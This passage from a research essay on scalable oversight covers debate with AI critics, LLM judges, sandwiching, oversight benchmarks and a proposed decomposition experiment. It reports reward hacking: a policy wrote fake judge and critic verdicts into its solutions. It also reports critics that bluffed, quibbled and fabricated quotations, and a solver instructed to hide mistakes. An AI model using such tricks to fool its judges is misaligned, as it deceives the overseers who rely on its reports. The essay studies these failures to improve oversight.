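$$\mathrm{MCC}=\frac{AD-BC}{\sqrt{(A+B)(C+D)(A+C)(B+D)}}$$

*A* is the number of correct solutions that the judge accepts and *B* the number it rejects. *C* is the number of wrong solutions it accepts and *D* the number it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness scores 0. Some invented figures for 100 solutions, 70 of them correct, show why this is more informative than accuracy:

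| | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Average reward | Verdicts that are right | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 63 of 70 | 9 of 30 | 72% | 84% | 0.61 |
| After the policy hacks the judge | 68 of 70 | 25 of 30 | 93% | 73% | 0.25 |

The hacked judge now misses almost all of the wrong solutions. It is still right 73% of the time only because most of the solutions are correct.

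This is roughly what happened without a critic. The reward kept rising while the MCC and the accuracy of the solutions fell. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak.

| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 4 | 74.7% |
| Automatic answer check | 1 | 77.3% |

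The researchers calculated the performance gap recovered using training without a critic as the lower reference point. With the unrounded figures,

$$\mathrm{PGR}=\frac{74.74-72.63}{77.30-72.63}=\frac{2.11}{4.67}\approx 0.45$$

The gap is less than five points, so a small change in either result would change this figure a lot. If the single run with automatic checks had peaked one point lower, debate would have recovered 57% of the gap, or 37% if it had peaked one point higher. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate reached the higher peak at 99.9%. They admit this is overconfident, because the calculation treats several attempts at one problem as independent.

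The two-point gain matters less than what happened after the peak, because a developer without gold labels can't tell when to stop.

Part of the benefit might have come from slower training. The debate runs used a learning rate four times lower, and only about half of each batch trained the policy to solve problems, which could delay hacking even if the critic didn't help. A baseline trained equally slowly would show how much the critic contributed.

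### What the solver and the critic learned

Without a critic, the policy learned to write the judge's verdict into its own solutions, using comments worded as if they came from the judge or from a critic who could find nothing wrong. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

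In one problem, a boss puts letters numbered 1 to 9 on top of a pile over the course of a day, and a secretary types whichever letter is on top whenever there is time. By lunch, the secretary has typed letter 8. In how many orders might the secretary type the remaining letters? The policy assumed that letter 9 would come next, so that only the choice among the first seven letters mattered, and answered 2⁷ = 128. But the secretary might have typed letter 9 before lunch, or might receive it later in the afternoon. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, there are *k* + 1 places for letter 9, plus the possibility that it is already done:

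$$\sum_{k=0}^{7}\binom{7}{k}(k+2)=448+256=704$$

The real judge accepted a solution in which the policy had included several made-up assessments by the judge and the critic, all favourable, and the remark "Easy win".

Such tricks carried over easily to new problems. When Kenton and colleagues trained the policy on only a fifth of the data, its mathematics improved less on unfamiliar problems, but the reduction had much less effect on its ability to persuade the judge. They suggest this is because a judge's weaknesses are similar from one problem to the next, while mathematical skills are more specific to particular problems.

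With a critic present, the solver did not develop the same tricks, although it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. In one debate, the solver had to find the smallest possible value of an expression in three positive numbers. It got its answer from a condition on an equation's derivative, but it needed one on the equation's roots. In well under 100 words, the critic pointed out that the solver's value gives the equation only one real root, while the problem requires three positive ones. The judge ruled against the solver.

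The critic had gone straight to the fatal step, as it should in theory, but the judge still reworked much of the problem instead of checking only that step. Kenton and colleagues explain that the judge has to rule on the final answer, and a flawed argument can still reach a correct one. A judge who accepts the criticism may therefore still need to solve the problem, in which case debate saves less effort than intended.

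The critic also became less honest. Its usual instructions were to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. But it received more reward when the judge rejected a solution, and by the end it rarely confirmed them. It pointed out steps that the solver had skipped, but it also quibbled about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. The quibbles seldom persuaded the judge in most of its eight verdicts.

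To find out whether the solver and critic were still improving, the researchers matched versions from slightly different points in training against each other. The solver seemed to stop improving after about 40% of the run and the critic after about 25%. In a separate experiment, they trained the critic with gold labels. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well when rewarded directly for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth. A critic can therefore detect a wrong solution and still have trouble convincing the judge.

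### Keeping the critic from winning too easily

In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critiques grew longer and the critic soon won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards long responses. The DeepMind researchers now think that debate training will probably lead the players to hack the judge unless developers restrict them. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all stopped the critic from winning almost every debate, but at 150 words it began to use bold type and emphatic language and still occasionally dominated. The limits also make it harder to explain subtle errors, which are the ones a judge most needs explained.

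The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the policy hacked this judge faster. Adding a critic helped, and letting the solver reply to the critic helped more. With the reply, the solver trained by the weak judge was nearly as accurate as the one trained by the standard judge with a single critique. The standard judge gained nothing from the reply, probably because it was already working well.

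In the debates behind this improvement, the critic made up quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question, and the solver replied in capital letters. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when it saw a reply.

Debate training also overrode instructions to cheat. Kenton and colleagues told the solver to hide a mistake that would lead to a wrong answer, and early in training it sometimes revealed this instruction in its solution. It later ignored the instruction and solved the problems properly, presumably because correct solutions were easier to defend. The baseline also recovered, but was easier to hack afterwards. The researchers acknowledge that an instruction in a prompt is a mild test, because a model that had learned to sabotage its work might be much harder to correct.

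Two simpler remedies did worse than the baseline. In one, the judge compared two solutions and rewarded the one it preferred. The policy hacked this reward faster, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. In the other, the policy had to write its solution as short numbered steps so that the judge could check them one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster. The researchers suspect that following the format took effort away from the mathematics.

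The failure of numbered steps is only limited evidence against decomposition. The policy trained to win chose how to divide the solution, and the judge still read all of it and gave a single verdict. Using a separate judge for each step, or having a neutral party divide the solution, might have worked better.

### When the judge benefits from a critic

Elasky and colleagues looked for conditions that predict whether a critic will help, without training any models. In each of five pairings, a stronger model acted as solver and critic, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The critic could agree with the solver if it thought the solution was right. In the comparison condition, the solver argued for its solution without a critic. The tasks were programming problems and visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2.

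The accuracy figures in the table come from *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a post by the same researchers. The last column shows the share of the judge's correct verdicts in which it had checked the solution for itself, first without a critic and then with one.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Change in the judge's accuracy | Judge checked the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Puzzles | +10.8 points | 88% → 91% |
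| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Puzzles | +10.9 points | 100% → 100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Code | +7.6 points | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Code | +1.3 points | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | +0.6 points | 67% → 53% |

In the first three pairings, the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judge rejected about as many correct solutions as before. The gains in the last two pairings were too small to distinguish from chance.

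Elasky and colleagues conclude that the critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and that the judge must check what the critic says instead of summarising it. Neither condition held in the two pairings that failed, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Models were better at checking answers than at producing them in all five pairings, including the two that failed, so that advantage alone wasn't enough.

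Even in a successful pairing, the judge may mostly be copying a better-informed critic. For the larger Qwen models, the judge's recall, the share of cases it identified correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some of the difference may arise because the critic makes more mistakes on harder problems. But the researchers suspect that much of the benefit comes from the judge accepting what the critic says without checking it, although they had told the judge to verify the solution.

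The measured benefit of a critic also depends on the baseline. On a set of mathematics problems added in the post, the gpt-oss judge scored 0.75 with debate and 0.68 when the solver argued unopposed. (The score averages the judge's performance on right and wrong solutions.) But it also scored 0.75 when it saw the solution with no argument, so the critic only undid the harm caused by the one-sided argument. On code, the larger Qwen judge scored 0.83 with debate and 0.66 with the solution alone, so the critic helped even compared with no argument.

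In these tests, further rounds of critique after the first hardly changed the verdicts. A commenter on the post objected that a critic who is free to agree isn't an opponent, and that the method is a grader with extra scaffolding. The researchers accept that their debates were not adversarial.

Earlier, in February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako had reported that debate did worse than unopposed argument in 11 of 16 conditions, partly because judges endorsed plausible arguments when both debaters were wrong. They tried many datasets before choosing the ones for their later work, dropping some because of faulty labels and others because the models already solved nearly everything. These are good reasons, but the later success still needs to be confirmed on tasks chosen in advance.

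### Choosing answers that survive criticism

In 2026, Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, an AI safety research group, used best-of-*n* sampling as a substitute for training because it takes less compute. They sampled 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and, in longer debates, 20 replies to each critique. They calculated which solution would win if the solver, the critic or both chose their best options from a smaller sample.

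Suppose the judge gives solution X a 90% chance of being correct, but only 30% after reading the most damaging critique. Solution Y gets 70% at first and 60% after its most damaging critique. A policy optimised against the judge alone would choose X, while one optimised against the judge and a strong critic would choose Y. The critic improves the policy only if correct solutions tend to survive criticism better than incorrect ones.

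An opposing critic generally kept the judge accurate. On programming problems, choosing the solution the judge rated highest lowered accuracy, and adding a critic reversed the decline. But a critic that chose its most effective critique worked no better, within the margin of error, than one that gave an ordinary critique. Replies to the critiques helped on programming and visual puzzles but hurt on formal proofs, where letting the solver reason longer worked better than debate.

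The method costs less than reinforcement learning, but each question still takes about 52,500 model calls and $500, so the main experiment had only 28 questions. The critics also had no private reasoning. They often suggested several faults and withdrew them before finding the real one, and by then the judge had reason to distrust them.

This result seems to conflict with DeepMind's, where critics that didn't train alongside the solver did no better than the baseline. The amount of optimisation may explain the difference. Reinforcement learning can optimise a policy much more than choosing the best of 10 or 20 solutions does, so the policy may find arguments that a fixed critic never catches. A critic that also trains can adapt to those arguments. Gould and colleagues likewise suspect that their solver wasn't under enough optimisation pressure to show the value of a better critic.

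### Why one judge held up and another did not

Training a critic can also make the judge worse. In a 2026 study that Kenton and colleagues compare with their own, Wells and colleagues trained a Qwen model to solve problems from MATH, an older set of competition questions, and to criticise the solutions. The critic learned to criticise solutions harshly whether or not they were wrong. In longer debates, it first agreed with the solution, then attacked it in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions, yet the solver's accuracy kept rising.

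That combination is less strange than it looks, because a solver learns from the difference between the rewards for right and wrong solutions. In this invented example, 70% of solutions are correct:

| | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Verdicts that are right | Advantage of being correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 90% | 60% | 75% | 30 points |
| Critic who attacks everything | 40% | 10% | 55% | 30 points |

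The critic makes the judge much less accurate, but a correct solution still earns 30 points more than a wrong one, so the solver has the same incentive to be right. Something similar may explain why, when DeepMind's researchers told a critic to mislead their weakened judge, the verdicts got worse but the solver improved about as much as before. A developer who only wants a better solver might tolerate less accurate verdicts, but one who also wants to use them to decide which answers to trust could not.

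The experiments differ in the difficulty of the task, the strength of the judge and the amount of optimisation:

| Experiment | Difficulty for the solver | Judge | Optimisation | Effect of the critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues, standard judge | Room to improve | Solves two-thirds of the problems alone | Reinforcement learning in both roles | Judge stays accurate for longer |
| Kenton and colleagues, weakened judge | Room to improve | Little or no reasoning | Reinforcement learning in both roles | Judge declines more slowly, especially with a reply |
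| Wells and colleagues | Mostly solved at the start | Weaker model | Reinforcement learning in both roles | Judge rejects more correct solutions, but the solver improves |
| Elasky and colleagues | Hard | Five models of varying strength | None | Judge improves in three of five pairings |
| Arcadia Alignment | Mostly hard questions | Gives a one-token verdict | Best of 10 or 20 | Solver usually improves |

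The task's difficulty matters because a critic needs real errors to find. If 95% of solutions are correct, a critic that gets no reward for agreeing can object honestly to only one in 20, and can win on the others only by misleading the judge. If 70% are correct, it can object honestly to six in 20. Kenton and colleagues stress that the model in Wells's study had nearly mastered its task, and they think this led the researchers to handicap it by shortening its reasoning.

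Bluffing is less likely to work against a stronger judge, because the judge can check more of the objections. More optimisation makes bluffing more likely, because an untrained critic has not yet learned which bluffs fool the judge. DeepMind's word limits gave the critic fewer chances to bluff, while the final turn in Wells's longer debates gave it more. These explanations fit the results, but the experiments differ in too many ways to show which factor matters most, and nobody has varied one factor alone across the whole range.

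The rules of debate may matter as much as the models. OpenAI's physics experiments moved away from free-form debate because dishonest debaters could dodge questions. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) returns to that format.

### What mathematics cannot show

DeepMind's standard judge could solve two-thirds of the competition problems itself, so it could often test an objection by working out the answer. A judge of a research plan can't do this. If the critic says that the experiment ignores a confounding factor and the solver replies that the factor is negligible, the judge may have no way to find out who is right, so the critic could gain as much from an imaginary factor as from a real one.

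Gold labels also helped the researchers see that debate was working. Without them, a developer could still notice a critic that wins nearly every debate. But if a critic wins 60% of debates about research plans, which have no gold labels, the developer couldn't tell from the win rate whether it was exposing weak plans or exploiting the judge. The developer would face the same uncertainty when choosing a word limit for these debates.

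Some evidence comes from human judges on factual questions. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two statements about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft. About half the participants began with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated the statements in three rounds of up to 100 words each.

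With debate, the share of people who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one statement, the share barely changed, from 51.3% to 48.8%. Debate therefore helped people correct false beliefs. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* had not tested this because its judges began with no strong opinion. The 57.6% is still close to the 50% that guessing would have scored, so an individual's verdict would be a very noisy reward. Combining several people's weighted votes raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

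Language models gained less as judges than the human participants did. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. The models started out knowing far more about the topics than the participants did, so the comparison doesn't show that people are better at judging debates in general. When groups of similar models discussed their verdicts, models in the minority gave up right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones.

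The debaters in this study had not trained to win, so, unlike DeepMind's critic, they had not learned their judges' weaknesses. Their questions also had answers the researchers could look up. In a dispute like the one between the two surgeons, a critic can make sure the judge hears about the risks, but it can't supply the missing gold label.

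## What experiment would show that oversight works?

To find out whether oversight works, researchers have to compare a judge's verdicts with the right answers. But the tasks that most need oversight, such as assessing a plan for research that nobody has carried out, have no known answers. Researchers therefore have to simulate the problem on a task with known answers. How much such a test shows depends on how closely the judge in the test resembles a real one and how hard the policy tries to exploit that judge.

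### Putting the model between two groups of people

The best-known experimental setup for this problem is sandwiching, which Cotra (2021) proposed in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. Researchers choose a task on which a model could do better than one group of people but worse than another. The less capable group tries to get good work out of the model by any method except asking the more capable group, who then score the result.

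One of Cotra's examples is translation between English and French. People fluent in both languages train a model to set the standard. People who know only one of the languages, perhaps with a dictionary, then try to train it to translate just as well. She suggests they try methods such as splitting the problem among many people and training models to explain technical terms. The method shouldn't rely on the researchers' own knowledge of the subject or require much more human work if the model were 10 or 100 times bigger.

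Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version in 2022. Their participants answered exam questions from a test called MMLU, and QuALITY questions about a story they had no time to read in full. They could chat with an AI assistant, a model with 52 billion parameters that often made mistakes. Each score for people comes from 100 questions:

| Who answered | Exam questions (MMLU) | Story questions (QuALITY) |
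|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, weighting votes by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model scored about ten points higher than the model alone. Some of their methods informally broke the task into parts. On the exam questions, they found it useful to ask whether each option was true or false, clearing the conversation each time. On the stories, they asked the model for a quotation and looked it up. They learned to trust its facts but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning.

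Participants also became too confident. With the model's help, their average confidence on the exam questions rose from 54% to 80%. The group's combined answer reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, on 84 of the 100 exam questions, but only 81% of those answers were right. On the stories, it reached 99% on 89 questions, and 88% of those answers were right. If a developer had rewarded only the exam answers that people were surest about, about one in five of the rewarded answers would still have been wrong. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept plausible-sounding false claims because they couldn't check them.

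The experiment was easier than real oversight in one respect, because participants saw the correct answer after each question and could learn which methods worked. This may not have mattered much, since their accuracy improved by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the work. A bigger limitation is that the researchers never trained the model on people's verdicts, so it had no chance to learn to fool them.

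### Tasks that can still serve

The 2022 assistant knew less than experts did. Current models match or beat specialists on many exam questions, so specialists can no longer act as the better-informed group on those questions. Researchers can still grade some tasks without specialists, however capable the model is, by running a program on hidden tests or comparing the answer to a competition problem with an answer key. The judge can then be a weaker model, or a person with too little time or skill to check the work.

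For tasks closer to research, Bowkis and colleagues suggest two sources of gold labels. One is work that experts can judge easily but other people can't. The other is finished research whose results appeared after the model's training data ended. Researchers could give a model the notes, code and interim documents from such a project and compare its next steps with those of the people who ran it. More projects are available for older models because their training data ended earlier, but those models are less capable.

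Bowkis and colleagues also suggest asking models to predict sets of related events. Unlike a set of separate exam questions, this would test whether a model can combine pieces of evidence that might all be wrong for the same reason.

The judge's handicap should match the problem that the method is meant to solve. Several debate experiments hid a story from the judge, so we can learn little from them about a judge who can read everything but doesn't understand it. A test of decomposition needs a judge who lacks time or skill.

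### Measuring whether honesty pays

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that judges' accuracy can be a misleading measure of whether oversight works. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to defend on a sample of school maths problems, it chose the right one more than 90% of the time. A judge who believed whatever the model said would have been just as accurate, even though a model that lied would always deceive that judge.

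Their alternative, the agent score difference (ASD), measures how much better a model does by arguing for the truth:

$$\mathrm{ASD}=\log p_{\text{true}}-\log p_{\text{false}}$$

Here *p*_true is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after a model has argued for it, and *p*_false is the probability that the judge gives a false answer after a model has argued for it. The two probabilities come from separate conversations, so they needn't add up to 1. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the ASD is about 0.29, and a model does better by arguing for the true answer. For the credulous judge, both probabilities are 1, so the ASD is zero.

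In a small demonstration with 100 maths problems and GPT-4o mini as the judge, debate gave the truth the largest advantage. A single one-sided argument, which stood in for ordinary RLHF, did no better than the judge's own opinion. Letting the judge question a lone adviser did worse than that. (For these results the researchers used a version of the measure based on squared errors.)

Researchers should calculate the difference between the judge's scores for right and wrong answers on the same scale as the training reward. Suppose that, as in the earlier example of a critic who attacks everything, the judge's probability falls from 90% to 40% for right answers and from 60% to 10% for wrong ones. The ASD rises from 0.41 to 1.39, which looks like a large improvement. But if the policy's reward is the judge's probability, a right answer still earns 30 percentage points more than a wrong one, the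 same as before.

The benchmark lets researchers compare methods before doing any training. But Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that its models argue for falsehoods only because a prompt tells them to. Over thousands of training updates, a policy might learn to lie much more convincingly.

### Experts who can only rule answers out

Some questions cover so many fields that no single expert can answer them. A cardiologist may not know what illness a patient has but still be sure that it isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate an AI system's accuracy from such partial knowledge.

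Suppose each question has *K* possible answers, and each answer belongs to a different specialist's field. For each question, the researchers pick a specialist at random and ask only whether the answer lies in that field. A "no" rules out one option. If *q* is the share of these questions on which the AI system avoids the option that the specialist ruled out, its estimated accuracy is

$$\hat A=(K-1)\,q-(K-2)$$

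Suppose each of 300 questions has four possible diagnoses, specialists rule out one diagnosis per question, and the system avoids the excluded diagnosis on 270 questions. Then *q* is 0.9, and the estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7. The formula works because a wrong answer matches the excluded diagnosis a third of the time on average, so a system that is wrong on 30% of the questions picks the excluded diagnosis on 10% of them.

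Each "no" gives researchers less information than a correct answer, so they need more labels. The method needs 1 + (*K* − 2)/*A* times as many to be as precise as ordinary labels, where *K* is the number of options and *A* is the system's true accuracy. That is about four times as many in the example, but 71 times with 16 options and an accuracy of 20%. When Yin and colleagues tested the method on Japanese financial reports from 16 industries, one set of estimates averaged 11%, with a typical error of 16 points.

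Specialists' mistakes are also magnified in the estimate. If 2% of the options they exclude are correct, the estimate in the example drops from 70% to about 66%. Yin and colleagues generated the specialists' replies from known answers, so they haven't tested how often real specialists make such mistakes.

This method could provide the gold standard for a sandwiching experiment on questions that no single expert can answer. But it needs a fixed list of possible answers, and it estimates average accuracy without showing which answers are right. It wouldn't help with a research plan that could go wrong in ways nobody has listed.

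### Widening the gap between judge and policy

A method that works when the policy is slightly more capable than its judge may fail when the policy is far more capable. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* estimates how quickly this happens by treating oversight as a game. Each model gets one rating as an overseer and another as the system that tries to defeat oversight, using the Elo system from chess. If the overseer's rating is *E*_O and its opponent's is *E*_P, the overseer's chance of winning is

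$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_P-E_O)/400}}$$

An overseer whose rating equals the model's has a 50% chance of winning, and one who is 400 points behind has a 9% chance. The researchers assume that a model's rating in a game stays flat while the model is too weak to play, rises linearly with its general ability once it can play, and levels off when extra ability stops helping. Ratings in tic-tac-toe level off early, for example, because two perfect players always draw.

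They fitted such lines to results from many models and estimated how often the overseer would succeed if the overseen model were 400 points ahead in general ability. The estimate was 51.7% for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for three other games, in which the stronger model tried to deceive or evade the weaker one. The debate figure is close to chance, since a judge who guessed would be right half the time, whereas random play would almost never win the other games.

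These figures take into account a chain of overseers, in which each model checks the next, slightly stronger one. Every link must succeed, so three links that each succeed 90% of the time give an overall success rate of 73%. The researchers tested only single links and estimated the results for chains by assuming that failures are independent. They also measured general ability with Chatbot Arena ratings, which partly reflect what users like. The estimates are therefore rough, but they show why a good test should include several gaps in ability instead of one.

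### A decisive test of decomposition

None of these designs tests whether splitting an answer into parts keeps the judge accurate while a policy learns to exploit that judge. Testing this requires a training experiment, and no published study seems to have made all the necessary comparisons.

A suitable task would be writing programs of several hundred lines, and a thorough set of hidden tests would provide the gold labels. The policy should see everything it needs to write a correct program, unlike the policy in the disputed reading experiment, which usually lacked the relevant passage. A weaker model would set the rewards during training, because people couldn't judge every program. Human programmers would judge samples from saved versions of each policy.

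Researchers would train copies of the same starting model in four arms:

| Arm | How the reward is set |
|---|---|
| Whole answer | The judge spends 20 minutes on the program and approves or rejects it |
| Split | The judge spends 90 seconds on each of ten parts and five minutes on how they fit together |
| Split with a critic | The same 20 minutes, including the time spent reading a critic's objections |
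| Correct labels | The hidden tests decide, without a judge |

The time limits apply to human judges, and a model judge would have an equivalent limit on how much it could read and write. If the limits differed between arms, splitting might do better only because the judge worked longer. The arms also need the same learning rate and number of updates, because slower training can delay reward hacking on its own. Somebody other than the policy should divide the program, since a policy trained to win approval could learn to put the divisions where they hide its mistakes.

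A fifth arm, in which the judge sees the whole program and a critic's objections, would be well worth adding. Without it, a good result from combining splitting with a critic might be due entirely to the critic.

Training should continue for at least three times as many steps as the whole-answer arm takes to reach its peak accuracy, because accuracy at the end matters more than the best score along the way. At regular intervals, the researchers would measure gold accuracy (the share of programs that pass the hidden tests) and false approvals (the share of wrong programs that the judge approves).

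For each judging method, they would also train a policy to hide flaws, rewarding it only when the judge approved a program that failed the hidden tests. This policy would search directly for errors that the judge overlooks, which ordinary training might take a long time to find. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a similar contest, in which one team prompts an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to catch them. Training is a harder test than prompting because the policy can find weaknesses that nobody thought to put in the prompt.

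### Results that would count against it

With so many measurements, researchers could probably find something encouraging in almost any outcome. They should therefore publish their criteria for failure before training starts. Each of these results would count against decomposition:

- At the end of training, the split arm is less than two points more accurate than the whole-answer arm.
- Accuracy in the split arm falls more than five points below its peak while the judge's approval keeps rising.
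- False approvals rise as much with split judging as with whole-answer judging.
- The flaw-hiding policy gets at least as many wrong programs past a judge who sees the parts as past one who sees the whole.
- A judge with a critic does as well on whole programs as on split ones.

The thresholds are a matter of judgement, but the researchers have to choose them before they see the data. They also need to confirm that judging whole answers caused a problem that decomposition could solve. If the whole-answer arm never declines, or training on correct labels barely beats it, the experiment hasn't tested whether decomposition helps, and the researchers need a harder task or a weaker judge.

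### How many questions and training runs

Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference in accuracy, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The number of test questions they need in each arm is about

$$n\approx\frac{2\,p(1-p)\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{\delta^2}$$

where *p* is the accuracy and δ is the difference. At 75% accuracy, detecting a two-point difference takes about 7,350 questions per arm, while a ten-point difference takes about 300. Giving every arm the same questions helps. If only 10% of the questions separate two policies, with one right and the other wrong, about 2,000 are enough to detect a two-point difference.

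False approvals need their own sample-size calculation because only wrong programs can be falsely approved. Detecting an increase in the false approval rate from 30% to 40% takes about 350 wrong programs per arm. A policy that is right 75% of the time would have to write about 1,400 programs to produce that many wrong ones. At 20 minutes per program, people would need about 470 hours to judge them for each saved version of the policy in each arm.

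More test questions can't make up for too few training runs. In the study of rubric dropout, two runs with the same settings differed by three points. If the scores of such runs have a standard deviation of two points, detecting a two-point difference takes about 16 runs per arm. For a ten-point difference, three runs per arm should be enough. So unless training is cheap, the experiment can detect only large improvements. That may be acceptable, because a judge who becomes two points more accurate is unlikely to become reliable.

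An average can also hide a rare but serious failure. Geoffrey Irving, who helped devise debate, has complained that later experiments on scalable oversight have been too weak to detect the obfuscated arguments that Barnes and Christiano described. Suppose such an argument is possible on 5% of questions and lowers the judge's accuracy on them by 50 points. Overall accuracy would then fall by 2.5 points, and detecting that drop would take about 4,700 questions per arm. If researchers chose only questions that allowed these arguments, a few dozen would be enough to detect the failure.

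Jacob Pfau, who works with Irving at the UK AI Security Institute, suggests a way to build a set of questions to test how often debaters can find robust arguments. The judge has to decide whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, and only the debaters can see the proof. A dishonest debater can describe a different proof that is also valid. The honest debater then has to argue about which proof a textbook would naturally use, and checking each step for errors won't settle that.

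### From checkable tasks to uncheckable ones

Even if split judging clearly succeeded on programs, that wouldn't show that it works on a plan to test whether a model is hiding its goals. Bowkis and colleagues point out that researchers can't directly measure transfer to a task if they can't score performance on it. They suggest either understanding generalisation well enough to predict it or getting better at judging the harder task. They also warn against being reassured by models' skill at writing. Writing has no exact standard of correctness, but ordinary feedback works because people can usually recognise good writing.

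Researchers can at least test the transfer on tasks with known answers. They could develop a method for splitting programs into parts and judging them, fix all its settings, and then use it on a different kind of task, such as predicting the results of finished research. They would look at the gold labels only once, after deciding whether to trust the method. Bowman and colleagues set the same goal for sandwiching, to find a technique that works on the first attempt without correction from experts.

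One successful rehearsal would be weak evidence. Even if a method worked the first time on 20 different kinds of task, its true failure rate on similar tasks could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. The rehearsal tasks would also be unusual, because somebody has to know the answers. Tasks without known answers may differ in ways that affect the judge, for example by depending more on points on which experts disagree.

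Pfau is more optimistic about transfer. He expects models to keep applying what they learn on checkable tasks to looser questions, and thinks the practical value of debate depends on how much effort it takes to make that transfer more reliable. If he is right, a rehearsal also needs a comparison with a policy trained on correct labels for checkable tasks and given no feedback on the new task. An oversight method would have to beat that policy to be worth the effort.
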